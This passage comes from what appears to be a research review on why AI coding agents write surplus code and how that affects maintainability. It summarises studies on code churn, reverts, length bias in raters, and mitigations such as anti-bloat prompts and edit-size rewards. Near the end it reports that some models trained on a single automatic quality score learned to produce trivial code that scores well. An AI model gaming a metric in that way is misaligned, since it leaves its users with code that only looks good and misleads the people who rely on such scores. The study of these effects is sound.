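
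Two of these tasks suggest why. In commons-bcel, a library for working with compiled Java programs, the messy version had two functions of several hundred lines each. The clean version replaced each with a short function that called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In a project called genie, the cleanup added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged. This gave the agent more code to look through, as a needless abstraction would, without making the relevant code easier to find, and the agent read 8% more tokens.

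The average saving in everyday work is probably smaller than 7%, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks in the parts of the code where the two versions differed most. SonarSource also has a commercial interest in the result, and its researchers selected the projects, created both versions and prepared the tasks. They do report the results less favorable to the company, including the equal pass rates and the tasks in which clean code led to an increase instead of a saving.

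### Do static metrics predict later difficulty?

Static metrics are easy to calculate before a merge, but in the CodeThread experiment they did not show which changes would cause trouble afterwards. The experiment tested four metrics on the first change: cyclomatic complexity, a related measure that penalises nesting, the number of executable lines, and a measure of length based on the symbols in the code. The odds ratios were between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no relationship.

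When the agent's second change added more lines to agent code than to human code, it was more likely to succeed on the human code (odds ratio 1.88). Reviewers can't use this as a warning when the first change is merged, because they don't yet know how large the second will be. The extra lines may also be a result of the agent's difficulties rather than the cause of its failure.

Together, the features explained only a small part of the variation in which starting point succeeded. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, an earlier abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that complexity and verbosity also rose more with agent code. If so, agent code scored worse overall, but the scores did little to predict which later tasks would fail.

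SlopCodeBench's erosion score was similarly poor at predicting later failures. In the SonarSource experiment, hundreds or thousands of extra warnings did not affect the pass rate and slightly changed the amount of reading.

There is better evidence that metrics can match human judgments of maintainability. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg et al., 2026) cites an earlier study in which CodeHealth scores matched those judgments more closely than competing metrics or the average human expert did. It also cites research linking poor CodeHealth to more defects and higher maintenance costs.

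Both findings can be true. A metric may reliably identify the worst file in a large company's codebase and still be useless for choosing between two versions of the same three functions. Two such versions usually have similar scores, and a later failure may depend on a single check that barely affects either score.

### If agents do the maintenance

Some people argue that tidy code will matter less as agents take over maintenance. Developers value short functions and clear names partly because people read slowly and can keep only so much in mind. An agent can read a long function in seconds and follow a chain of calls without getting bored.

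The SonarSource experiment partly supports this argument. Claude Code had equal pass rates in messy and tidy projects, and the extra reading in messy ones was modest. A team would need many agent runs before a 7% saving made up for the days a developer spent tidying. But the experiment covered only single tasks that the agent usually completed, and the penalty could be greater on harder tasks or after many rounds of changes. The researchers also did not check whether the agent's own additions were messier in the messy projects.

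In the CodeThread experiment, agents' later work suffered most clearly when existing code handled errors or inputs in slightly unexpected ways. A team that let agents maintain its code could perhaps tolerate long functions and repeated phrases, but it would still need to remove fallbacks that hide failures.

The argument also assumes that agents do the maintenance, but in the public projects studied so far, people do most of it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people make almost nine in ten of the later commits that modify agent code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people do about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files. Some of those people may have used AI without the record showing it, and their share could fall quickly as agents improve. For now, writing code only for agents to read would make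 maintenance harder for the people who still do most of it.

### How well people know code they did not write

People may find agent code hard to change simply because nobody on the team wrote it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short Java function alone and produced another with an AI chatbot, then tried to find faults the researchers had planted in both.

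On average, people finished 20% faster and found 11% more of the faults when working on code they had written themselves. People who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well. The chatbot ran Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, and each task needed only one function, so the gap could be quite different for a large change by a current agent.

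Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an older model. The agent group produced more complete games but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked.

All the students then had to add features to their games with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they had started with more complete games, but did worse once the researchers adjusted for that. Needing to understand the code seems to have cancelled out much of the benefit of starting with better code.

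This study also has a little evidence about bloat. Among the students who used the agent, those whose code had fewer lines of JavaScript and a smaller share of comments understood it better. But only 27 students used the agent, and Balepur and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. Students who understood the task well may have given the agent more precise instructions and so received shorter code. Some students also said comments and separate, well-named functions helped them add the new features.

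### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies took a bloated change, removed only the surplus, and measured how well people worked with each version, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The closest is the experiment on comments by Nielebock and colleagues, who found almost no effect. Wrappers, unused options and duplicate functions might have more effect, because a developer has to work out what they do before changing anything near them.

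The phone example shows how such an experiment could work. Researchers would first correct the agent's fallback so that both versions showed the customer an error and behaved the same way. They would then ask some developers to make the short version accept numbers beginning with 00, and others to do the same with the version that has the extra class and the copied checks. They would time the work and test whether the sign-up and profile pages both accepted the new numbers. They would need to repeat this with many changes, because a result from one example might not apply to others.

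The main difficulty would be recruiting enough people. Borg and colleagues set a target of 128 people to detect a medium-sized effect. By the same standard calculation, detecting a small effect would take nearly 800. Researchers would need fewer people if each one worked on both bloated and trimmed code, in different programs, because this would cancel out much of the difference in speed between developers.

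## What happens to the code over months

Researchers have searched the public history of projects on GitHub for harm that builds up slowly. Their studies count everything an agent wrote, not only the unnecessary parts, and mostly cover agents from 2024 and 2025.

### After projects adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A project counts as an adopter from its first commit containing a file of instructions for Cursor, in most cases between August 2024 and March 2025. The study matches these projects with 1,380 others that used the same programming languages, had a similar record of activity, and never added such a file. It compares the two groups using difference-in-differences on monthly data from January 2024 to August 2025.

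| Measure | Average change after adoption | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% | Two months |
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | Two months |
| Warnings from SonarQube | +30.3% | Persisted; monthly estimates run to six months |
| Complexity | +41.6% | Persisted; monthly estimates run to six months |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) | – |

The gains in speed were large but brief. In the first month, projects added roughly three to five times as many lines as they would have without Cursor, and made 55.4% more commits. The increase in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that neither measure was significantly higher.

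Warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase, so they tend to rise as a project grows. In a second analysis, which adjusted more closely for growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9%. He and colleagues conclude that projects collected more warnings largely because they produced more code, and that the code was also more complex for its size. But if some of the growth was surplus code, adjusting for growth hides part of the surplus code's effect.

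The second analysis also suggests that complexity slowed later work. Among codebases of the same size, higher complexity in one month led to fewer added lines in the next. The paper reports a 64.5% drop when complexity doubles, but its coefficient of −0.718 implies a drop of about 39% (1 − 2^−0.718) if both quantities are logarithms, as the paper's other calculations assume. At that rate, the extra 9% of complexity would reduce added lines by about 6%.

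That is far too little to explain why the early gains disappeared. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to rise by roughly 300% to cancel them. They suspect instead that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers edited Cursor's instruction file, which suggests they were still using it, projects did keep adding more lines, but those may have been busier months.

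The number of lines added is also a flawed measure of speed when some of those lines may be unnecessary, because a project would seem to slow down if it stopped padding its code.

The instruction file shows that someone tried Cursor, but not how much the team used it. Cursor's agent came out only in November 2024, so some adopters began with its earlier features. Analyzing only the earlier or only the later adopters did not change the main results. Many of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the estimates give the effect of adding Cursor to the usual practice of the time.

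### Reverts within 90 days

Kraishan collected 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, all in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, and followed 26,283 merged ones for 90 days.

| Author | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days | Odds ratio compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 |
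| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 |
| Humans | About 3,000 | 11.5% | – |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, and they differed from each other much more than either did from people. An average for all agents would therefore hide most of what Kraishan found.

These rates may be too high for every group. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that the pull request had changed most. As described, this method could also count commits that undid someone else's change to that file. It would miss cases where a developer rewrote the code without calling it a revert.

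The comparison with people is also limited because the human and agent changes came from partly different projects. The human changes came from 810 projects in which agents also worked, and those projects supplied 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. At least 8,000 of the Codex changes in the table must therefore have come from projects with no human changes in the sample. If developers in those projects rarely revert anything, perhaps because one person runs the project alone, Codex would look better for reasons unrelated to its code.

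### How dividing by size can flatter a long change

Kraishan also measured churn, defined as the number of later commits for every 100 lines in the original change:

churn = 100 × commits to the most-changed file within 90 days ÷ lines changed

Suppose two changes each need five follow-up commits. If one has 50 lines and the other has 500, their churn is 10 and 1 commits per 100 lines, respectively. The second looks ten times easier to maintain, although developers returned to both equally often. If both changes do the same job and 450 of the 500 lines are padding, the padding accounts for the entire difference in churn.

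The same thing would happen in the phone example. With three follow-up commits each, the six-line version would have a churn of 50 and the agent's fifteen-line version a churn of 20.

By this measure, no agent's code needed significantly more follow-up than people's. Claude Code had the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people. But its median change was 495 lines long, compared with 52 for people. If changes of both lengths received 2.75 later commits on average, churn would be about 0.6 for the longer change and 5.3 for the shorter one, so the difference in length could explain almost the entire gap.

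Kraishan's commit counts, before adjusting for size, support this. Files changed by Claude Code received fewer later commits than files changed by people, but the difference was negligible. Files changed by Copilot received the fewest, and this difference was small but clearer. Files changed by Codex received very slightly more than those changed by people.

Raw counts can be unfair in the other direction, because a change that adds ten features usually needs more follow-up than a change that adds one. Ideally, researchers would divide the counts by the amount of work the developer requested, but pull requests don't record that. Comparing long and short solutions to the same task would avoid the problem.

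*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026), which *Merged, Not Measured* cites, has the same difficulty. The researchers studied 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, running SonarQube on each Python project just before and just after the fix. The paper reports that 190 of the fixes (15.7%) introduced at least one new problem. The average ranged from 0.5 problems per fix for Codex to 8.3 for Cursor, but a single fix accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331. The differences between agents were no longer significant after the researchers divided by the number of lines changed.

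Cynthia and colleagues conclude that agents with more problems had mostly made larger changes, not worse ones. That is a fair reading of quality per line, but the project has to maintain every line. If a fix is long because the agent added things nobody needed, its length is part of the problem. The most common maintenance problems were repeated text strings, overly complex functions and unused parameters, and at least the unused parameters are unneeded by definition. The study doesn't compare agents with humans. It also stops at the merge, so it can't show how long any of the problems lasted.

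### Whether developers rewrite agents' code sooner

Agents did worse in an April 2026 study of shorter periods, *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*. Popescu, Gros and colleagues collected about 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025 and sampled 1,560 commits from merged pull requests for each of five agents and for people. After three days, nearly half of the human commits still had all their added lines, a higher share than for any agent. The human share was also higher after one week and after three weeks.

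Agents' commits also had more churn, measured here as the share of lines in the affected files that were new or rewritten. Claude Code's churn was particularly high. All the differences between agents and people were statistically significant, but most were small. In random pairs of one human and one agent commit, the human commit kept more of its lines only 5 to 14 percentage points more often than the agent commit did.

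*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found no sign that agents' code was short-lived in 215 established projects. The study tested a concern from GitClear's reports that developers merge AI-written code quickly and soon replace it. It followed 648,959 lines from the merge until someone changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025, at least five months after each merge. By then, developers had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines.

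Within the same project, a line written by an agent was about 17% less likely to be changed at any given time than one written by a person. This difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex and did not appear in the first two weeks. Devin's code lasted about as long as human code.

The result depends on giving every pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary project that has 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody changes. Developers changed 91% of the code if every line counts equally, but only 1% if every pull request does. When the researchers gave every line equal weight in the real data, the difference between agents and people was no longer significant.

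Code that nobody changes isn't necessarily good code. An unused class can stay in a project for years because nobody has a reason to open the file or nobody is sure it is safe to delete. A study of how long code survives would count that class as a success.

The reason for a later change is more informative than its date. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) classified the reasons for changes in 182 projects that regularly used agents, from May 2025 to the end of May 2026. Developers changed agent-written and human-written lines at about the same overall rate, but they made corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) to agent-written lines at a 46% higher rate.

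When agents wrote a larger share of a project's code in one month, the project tended to need more corrective work the next month, including work by people. The extra maintenance was about 6% greater for every additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. Xia and Miller can't tell whether more review would have prevented it, because projects that skip reviews may also test less.

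### Why the results conflict

| Study | Projects | Window | Compared with | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 806 adopters of Cursor | Monthly, January 2024 to August 2025 | 1,380 similar projects without Cursor's instruction file | Speed, warnings, complexity and duplication |
| Kraishan | More than 100 stars | 90 days after the merge | Human changes, partly from the same projects | Reverts and later commits to one file |
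| Popescu and colleagues | Mostly few or no stars | Three days to three weeks after a commit | Human commits, not matched by project | Share of lines kept, rewritten or deleted |
| Rahman and colleagues | 215 established projects | At least five months after the merge | Human code in the same projects | Time until each line changed |
| Xia and Miller | 182 projects with regular agent use | Up to 13 months after the merge | Human code in the same projects | Time until each line changed, and why |

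Kraishan and Popescu et al. both report churn, but they count different things. If an agent adds 200 lines and someone rewrites 180 of them in a single commit the next day, Kraishan's formula gives a churn of 0.5, as low as Claude Code's median, even though only 10% of the lines lasted a day by Popescu et al.'s survival measure.

The two studies also start measuring at different points. Kraishan starts at the merge, while Popescu and colleagues start at the first commit that contains the agent's code, which normally comes before the review. Their study could therefore count corrections requested by a reviewer as churn, while Kraishan's would not.

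The projects also differ. In Popescu and colleagues' collection, 75% of Codex's pull requests were in projects with no stars, compared with 41% of the human ones. Many projects without stars are personal and new, and people often rewrite new projects, whoever wrote the first version. The researchers sampled commits across levels of popularity to reduce this problem, but they don't report comparing agents and people within the same project.

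*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, by the same team as *Will It Survive?*, tests how much such choices matter by applying a close approximation of Popescu and colleagues' method to the team's own 215 projects. After three weeks, 91.7% of human lines were unchanged, compared with 81.8% of Claude Code's and 88.6% of Devin's. The result reversed for Codex and Copilot, with 93.2% and 96.1% of their lines unchanged. The different projects may explain some of the reversal. So may the earlier start in Popescu and colleagues' study, since the team could not identify the first commit of each pull request.

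They also ran 88 analyses with different ways of tracking, weighting and comparing the code. Of the 44 that covered Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together, 24 found that agents' code lasted longer than human code, 19 found no difference, and one found that human code lasted longer. Copilot accounted for most of the effect. Of the 44 analyses of Devin's code, 40 found no difference.

When researchers treated every line as separate evidence, Devin's code seemed to need changes sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. After they accounted for links between lines in the same project, only three of those 15 results remained, about what chance would produce. The adjustment matters because one reformatting commit can change thousands of lines at once, which makes it closer to one event than to thousands.

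The higher rate of bug fixes that Xia and Miller found is also uncertain. In a similar analysis of the 215 projects, the rate was 32% lower for agents' code than for human code with one method of classifying commits and 37% higher with another. Neither difference was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's data are newer and cover a longer period, so they may show a difference that the older data could not.

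### Problems that stay in the code

For *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues ran automatic checkers on the code before and after 302,579 commits by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin, in 6,299 projects with at least 100 stars. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the problems introduced were still in the latest versions of the projects.

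Nearly nine in ten of the problems were code smells, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The most common, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches every kind of error, as the agent's fallback did in the phone example. The researchers also found more than 52,000 unused variables, parameters and arguments combined.

| Age of the problem | Problems tracked | Still present |
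|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

About the same share of these problems remained at every age. If developers removed them at a steady rate, a far smaller share of the older ones would remain. Developers may remove most problems soon after they appear and leave the rest alone, but the older problems also came from different tools and projects, which could affect the comparison.

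Individual cases fit the first explanation. In the web archiving tool ArchiveBox, someone fixed a catch-all error handler within hours. In firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, a reference to a nonexistent variable lasted 42 days. In December 2024, Devin added a web request with no time limit, which could leave a program waiting forever. The request was still in the project's latest version when the researchers checked.

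Some of the problems that disappeared may never have reached users, because Liu and colleagues searched every branch of each project and may have included code that nobody merged. Their tracking was also sometimes wrong about whether a problem was still present. It was right in 84.8% of the 99 cases that two of them checked by hand.

The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether problems introduced by people last as long. AI-written commits also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they added. But they added about 1.5 security problems for each one they removed.

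### Tasks, authors and the age of the evidence

Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and this choice affects how long the code lasts. A correction in rarely changed code may survive for years whoever writes it, while code for a new feature often changes within weeks. When Rahman and colleagues compared pull requests of the same type in the same project, code from the four agents other than Devin still lasted longer than code written by people. But a "bug fix" can be a one-line correction or the result of a week's investigation, and developers may keep the harder ones for themselves.

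Researchers also can't be sure who wrote the code. Popescu and colleagues note that Codex often records its work under the developer's own account and that users can switch off the label Claude Code adds, so some supposedly human code came from agents. Rahman and colleagues also found the reverse when they audited 325 pull requests attributed to agents. People had made all the substantive changes in 6% of the pull requests and some of them in another 22%.

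Both kinds of error make agents and people look more alike. Suppose developers really revert 12% of agents' changes and 8% of people's, but agents wrote a quarter of the changes labelled as human. The measured human rate would then be 9%, and the gap would shrink from 4 percentage points to 3.

All of these studies use public code. Kraishan looked only at fairly popular projects, as did Liu and colleagues, and reviewers on such projects may catch more before the merge. Half of the projects that adopted Cursor had three contributors or fewer. He and colleagues suggest that companies with compulsory reviews and testing might stop problems from building up, but that employees might also have to keep using a tool they dislike. The nearest evidence from private code comes from the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, where bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

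Xia and Miller's study has the longest follow-up of any with a human comparison, at up to 13 months for the earliest code and much less for code merged near the end. Liu and colleagues tracked some older problems, but without a human comparison. Companies often use software for far longer than 13 months.

A year of follow-up also means the agents are at least a year old when the results appear. None of these studies includes code written after May 2026. The results may overstate the long-run harm if newer agents write less surplus code, as their verbosity scores on SlopCodeBench suggest, or understate it if developers now merge more code without reading it.

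## Why agents write too much, and what reduces it

Researchers have blamed surplus code on how companies train models, how much of a project an agent reads, its lack of memory between sessions, and vague requests. Some of these explanations have much better evidence than others.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an extreme example of a model writing too much. A short Python function had a bug that a developer could fix by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values. Both fixes passed the same five tests. Among models that solved the task on all five attempts, the typical number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60. All the models received the same code and request, so the task alone can't explain the extra code.

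Forgotten debugging code doesn't explain much of the unneeded code either. Goel and colleagues replayed each agent's work and traced every block of the final change to the step that last altered it. On SWE-bench Verified, only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks (3.9%) came from debugging steps, while 83% came from steps in which the agent was writing the fix. Before their main experiment, they had predicted that debugging would account for at least 40% of unneeded edits. AI models classified many of the steps and no person checked the labels, but the difference is too large for a few errors to matter.

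### Raters and judges that favour length

Companies train models partly on ratings. People or AI judges compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judges prefer longer answers, the model being trained learns to write more.

Researchers had found this effect in ordinary text before 2025. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, cites earlier work in which most of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. Some newer AI judges still favor longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked medical answers 1.31 places higher each time the length doubled.

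Some evidence suggests that people prefer longer answers about code too. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated code with comments as more helpful than code without them. *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow* (2026) found a small correlation between an answer's length and its usefulness score, but this may be because longer answers contain more information.

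Developers also disagree widely about how much commenting they like. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, asked 73 experts to rate their preference between pairs of Python solutions on a scale from 0 to 5. When the solutions differed in how heavily they were commented, two experts' ratings of the same pair were 1.93 points apart on average, compared with about 1.94 for ratings picked at random. Any default amount of commenting will therefore seem excessive to some developers.

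AI judges of code respond to superficial features. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that judges were more likely to accept wrong code after researchers lengthened its variable names or added comments vouching for it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard changed only the judge's instructions and found that cues about length, among others, shifted the verdicts.

The evidence closest to training comes from *CodeScaler* (2026), which describes a reward model for code. The model's top-scoring answers were 28% longer when they were wrong than when they were right. Among its lowest-scoring answers, correct ones were half as long as incorrect ones. This looks like a bias towards length, but problem difficulty could produce the same pattern, because hard problems need longer code and lead to more wrong answers.

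There is good evidence that many judges favour length, but not that this preference makes coding agents write surplus code. Kadam points out that nobody has directly studied the link between the preference and code quality. If the link exists, it would more easily explain long descriptions and heavy commenting, which a rater sees at once, than unnecessary classes.

### Rewards that check only the tests

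Coding models also learn by attempting tasks and receiving a reward when their code works. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward for passing every test "a standard recipe" for training software agents. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) based its reinforcement learning reward only on the final result of running the code, scored 0 or 1.

With such a reward, both versions of the phone change would score 1 if the tests used only valid numbers, so the unnecessary class would not lower the agent's score. An extra check might occasionally help the agent pass a test. Training would therefore not discourage surplus code and might slightly encourage it.

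Zhu and colleagues tested part of this argument by training Qwen3-4B, a small model, to repair short functions. They measured surplus as follows:

excess = share of the code the model changed − share the smallest fix would change

One study counts code in tokens, such as names and operators. The average excess was 0.189 with a reward for correct repairs alone, and 0.050 with an added penalty for larger edits. This is good evidence that what a reward leaves out affects how much a model writes, but it doesn't show that rewarding only tests makes models wordier than they already were.

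*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence for this explanation in a comparison of 28 repair systems. Successful changes by the 12 systems that solved the most tasks were on average 223% larger than the developers' changes, compared with 118% larger for the 12 that solved the fewest. Systems that revised their work repeatedly also made larger changes than those that didn't. But the systems differed in many other ways, and some of the extra lines were tests or scripts for reproducing the bug.

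### Reading, memory and vague requests

Limited reading can't fully explain why agents fail to reuse existing functions. An agent can't reuse a function it never finds, but the agents in RepoReuse read nearly all of their own relevant functions and still often failed to reuse them.

Showing an agent more code may not help. Luo and colleagues compared systems by how they supplied code to the model:

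| Code supplied to the model | Average size compared with developers' changes |
|---|---|
| Organised by structure, such as functions and classes | +73% |
| Chosen as the work proceeds | +106% |
| The whole project | +221% |
| A fixed amount of text | +300% |

Typical changes differed much less than these averages did, because a few enormous changes can raise an average a lot. Still, the pattern suggests that how the code is organised matters more than how much of it the agent sees.

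The evidence that fresh sessions cause duplication is weaker. SlopCodeBench and RepoReuse both found growing duplication, but neither reports a test in which the agent kept its memory between stages, so they can't show how much forgetting contributes. In RepoReuse, giving the agent a short list of earlier functions greatly improved reuse, but giving it the full source code did not. This suggests that a longer memory might not help unless it directed the agent to the right functions.

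The evidence about vague requests is better. Zhu and colleagues planted small mistakes in 400 Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible fix for each. They asked models to fix the functions, then repeated the request with an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. With that instruction, the average excess over the smallest fix fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 model configurations. The share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

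Three experienced developers also compared 100 pairs of working repairs. In about 95% of the cases with a clear majority, they found the repair with less excess by this measure easier to review.

Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that systems with explicit instructions to keep changes small made changes 209% larger than developers' changes, compared with 191% larger for systems without those instructions. The designers may have added the instructions because their systems wrote too much, which would hide any benefit. Zhu and colleagues gave the same models both requests, so their result is more convincing, but it applies to small bugs in functions averaging about ten lines. An agent that builds a new feature makes many more decisions, and the instruction to "keep the original code" applies to few of them.

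### Telling agents to avoid bloat

SlopCodeBench tested instructions on larger programs that agents built in stages. Orlanski and colleagues compared three sets:

- **Basic** instructions were the ones from the main experiment, which don't mention quality.
- **Anti-bloat** instructions added warnings against extra defensive checks, trivial wrappers, unnecessary comments, variables used only once, long chains of conditions and very large functions.
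- **Plan-first** instructions told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then improve the code. They included most of the same warnings, so this was not a test of planning alone.

| Model | Instructions | Checkpoints passed | New features passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
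| | Anti-bloat | 11.2% | 23.5% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 21.4% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-bloat | 9.2% | 25.5% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 25.0% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-bloat | 9.2% | 24.0% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 24.0% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

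Both new sets of instructions improved both quality scores for all three models, and the anti-bloat set always helped more. With the anti-bloat set, GPT-5.5's erosion was well below the human projects' average of 0.34, and its verbosity was close to their average of 0.19. Some of this improvement may be limited to the scores, because the instructions named several habits that the scores measure.

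The instructions also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1% across the three models. GPT-5.5 passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints with the basic instructions, but 18 with the anti-bloat instructions and 16 with the plan-first ones. The number of checkpoints passed by the other two models fell by less or not at all. A fourth model, MiniMax M2.7, passed one more checkpoint with the anti-bloat instructions than without them.

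These differences could partly be luck, since the results list only one run for each GPT model and set of instructions, and one early mistake can cause several failures. But the agents may have left out checks that the programs needed. With the plan-first instructions, all three models did slightly better on tests of core features, even though they passed fewer checkpoints in full. They must therefore have done worse on less central requirements, such as handling errors and unusual input.

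### Why a better start did not stop the decline

The agents' code still generally got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-bloat instructions finished with better code than it started with. The agents received the instructions again at every checkpoint, so forgetting them can't explain the decline.

The anti-bloat instructions may have contributed to the decline. From the second checkpoint on, they included the line "focus only on adding in the new features", which discourages the agent from reorganising old code. But the code also got worse under the plan-first instructions, even though they included a request for improvements.

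A more general reason is that an agent can't know what the next specification will require. The web shop's two-line function for texting customers was fine until the shop added emails and delay notices, and then someone had to restructure the code to keep it clean. Orlanski and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

The better start was still valuable. GPT-5.5's average erosion was 28 percentage points lower with the anti-bloat instructions, and quality worsened by about 1.3 points per checkpoint on average. At that rate, the advantage would take more than 20 checkpoints to disappear, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight.

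Kadam tested general requests for quality on four models, using standard coding benchmarks and giving each model one attempt per task. The requests increased the number of maintainability problems that automatic checkers found and left complexity almost unchanged. Specific warnings may work better, but the two experiments used different tasks and measures.

### Rewarding smaller changes

Training could make restraint a habit, so that developers wouldn't have to ask for it. Zhu and colleagues did this with small Qwen3 models in four steps:

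1. They planted between one and ten mistakes in working programs.
2. The model wrote 16 repairs for each program.
3. A program ran the tests and measured each repair's excess.
4. Training made repairs with higher rewards more likely.

A repair that failed the tests received −0.2. One that passed received:

reward = 0.1 − excess

A correct repair with an excess of 0.05 therefore scored 0.05, while a correct repair with an excess of 0.40 scored −0.30, lower than the score for a wrong answer. This severe penalty did not reduce correctness. The model repaired 78.2% of programs with kinds of mistakes it had not seen in training, compared with 73.5% when the reward covered only correctness. Its score on a separate coding test rose slightly, from 32.6% to 33.2%.

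Training the model to copy ideal repairs worked badly. The model fixed 93.2% of programs with familiar kinds of mistakes but only 45.8% of those with new kinds, and its score on the separate coding test fell by 14.9 points.

The trained models also made smaller edits when trying to fix real Java bugs. The 4-billion-parameter model's average edit shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, while the share of bugs it fixed fell only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the model fixed so few bugs.

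The method would be harder to apply to everyday work because the reward compares each repair with a known smallest fix, which doesn't exist for most new features. A penalty on every added line could also discourage tests or a reorganisation that the project needs. The penalty might encourage reuse when calling a function is shorter than copying it, but the experiment didn't measure that.

Correcting length bias in reward models carries a similar risk. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two such corrections made the reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their error rate on requests where people preferred the longer answer. Kadam found that some models trained on a single automatic quality score learned to produce trivial code that scores well.

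### A separate simplification pass

Another approach is to let the agent finish and then shorten its work. Luo and colleagues built a tool called RECAP that does this:

1. It collects the bug report, the relevant code and the agent's change.
2. A filter decides whether to try to simplify the change. In the default mode, it always does.
3. A second model, based on Qwen3.5-27B, rewrites the change. The researchers trained it on 5,540 examples, most of which pair a long change with a shorter one.
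4. If tests are available, RECAP can keep the shorter version only when it passes them.

RECAP simplified changes from four repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. The changes were on average 242% larger than the developers' changes before simplification and 4% larger afterwards.

In its default mode, RECAP broke 93 of the 1,300 working fixes, or about 7%, but it also repaired 121 changes that had failed, so the total number of solved tasks rose slightly. When RECAP kept only versions that passed the benchmark's own tests, it broke none by that measure, and the changes were 19% larger than the developers'. Those tests check the finished fix, and a team working on a new bug wouldn't normally have them.

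RECAP's results depended on its special training. When the researchers simply asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the changes, each system lost between 29 and 44 solved tasks. A version of RECAP's model trained only to imitate short changes also cut too much. It improved after a second round of training that contrasted good short changes with its own bad attempts.

The size figures may overstate the benefit. SWE-bench keeps developers' tests separate from their fixes, so a tool that cuts an agent's change to the size of the developers' fix may be deleting useful tests.

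### Removing code block by block

Goel and colleagues tried three ways to clean up agents' changes on SWE-bench Verified without using the benchmark's hidden tests. The first stopped the agent as soon as its own tests passed. The second, a self-audit, asked the model to justify each block of its change and removed any it couldn't justify. The third removed blocks one at a time, ran the agent's tests and the project's existing tests after each removal, and restored the block if a test failed.

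They counted a block as needed if the task's tests failed without it or the developer's version behaved the same way.

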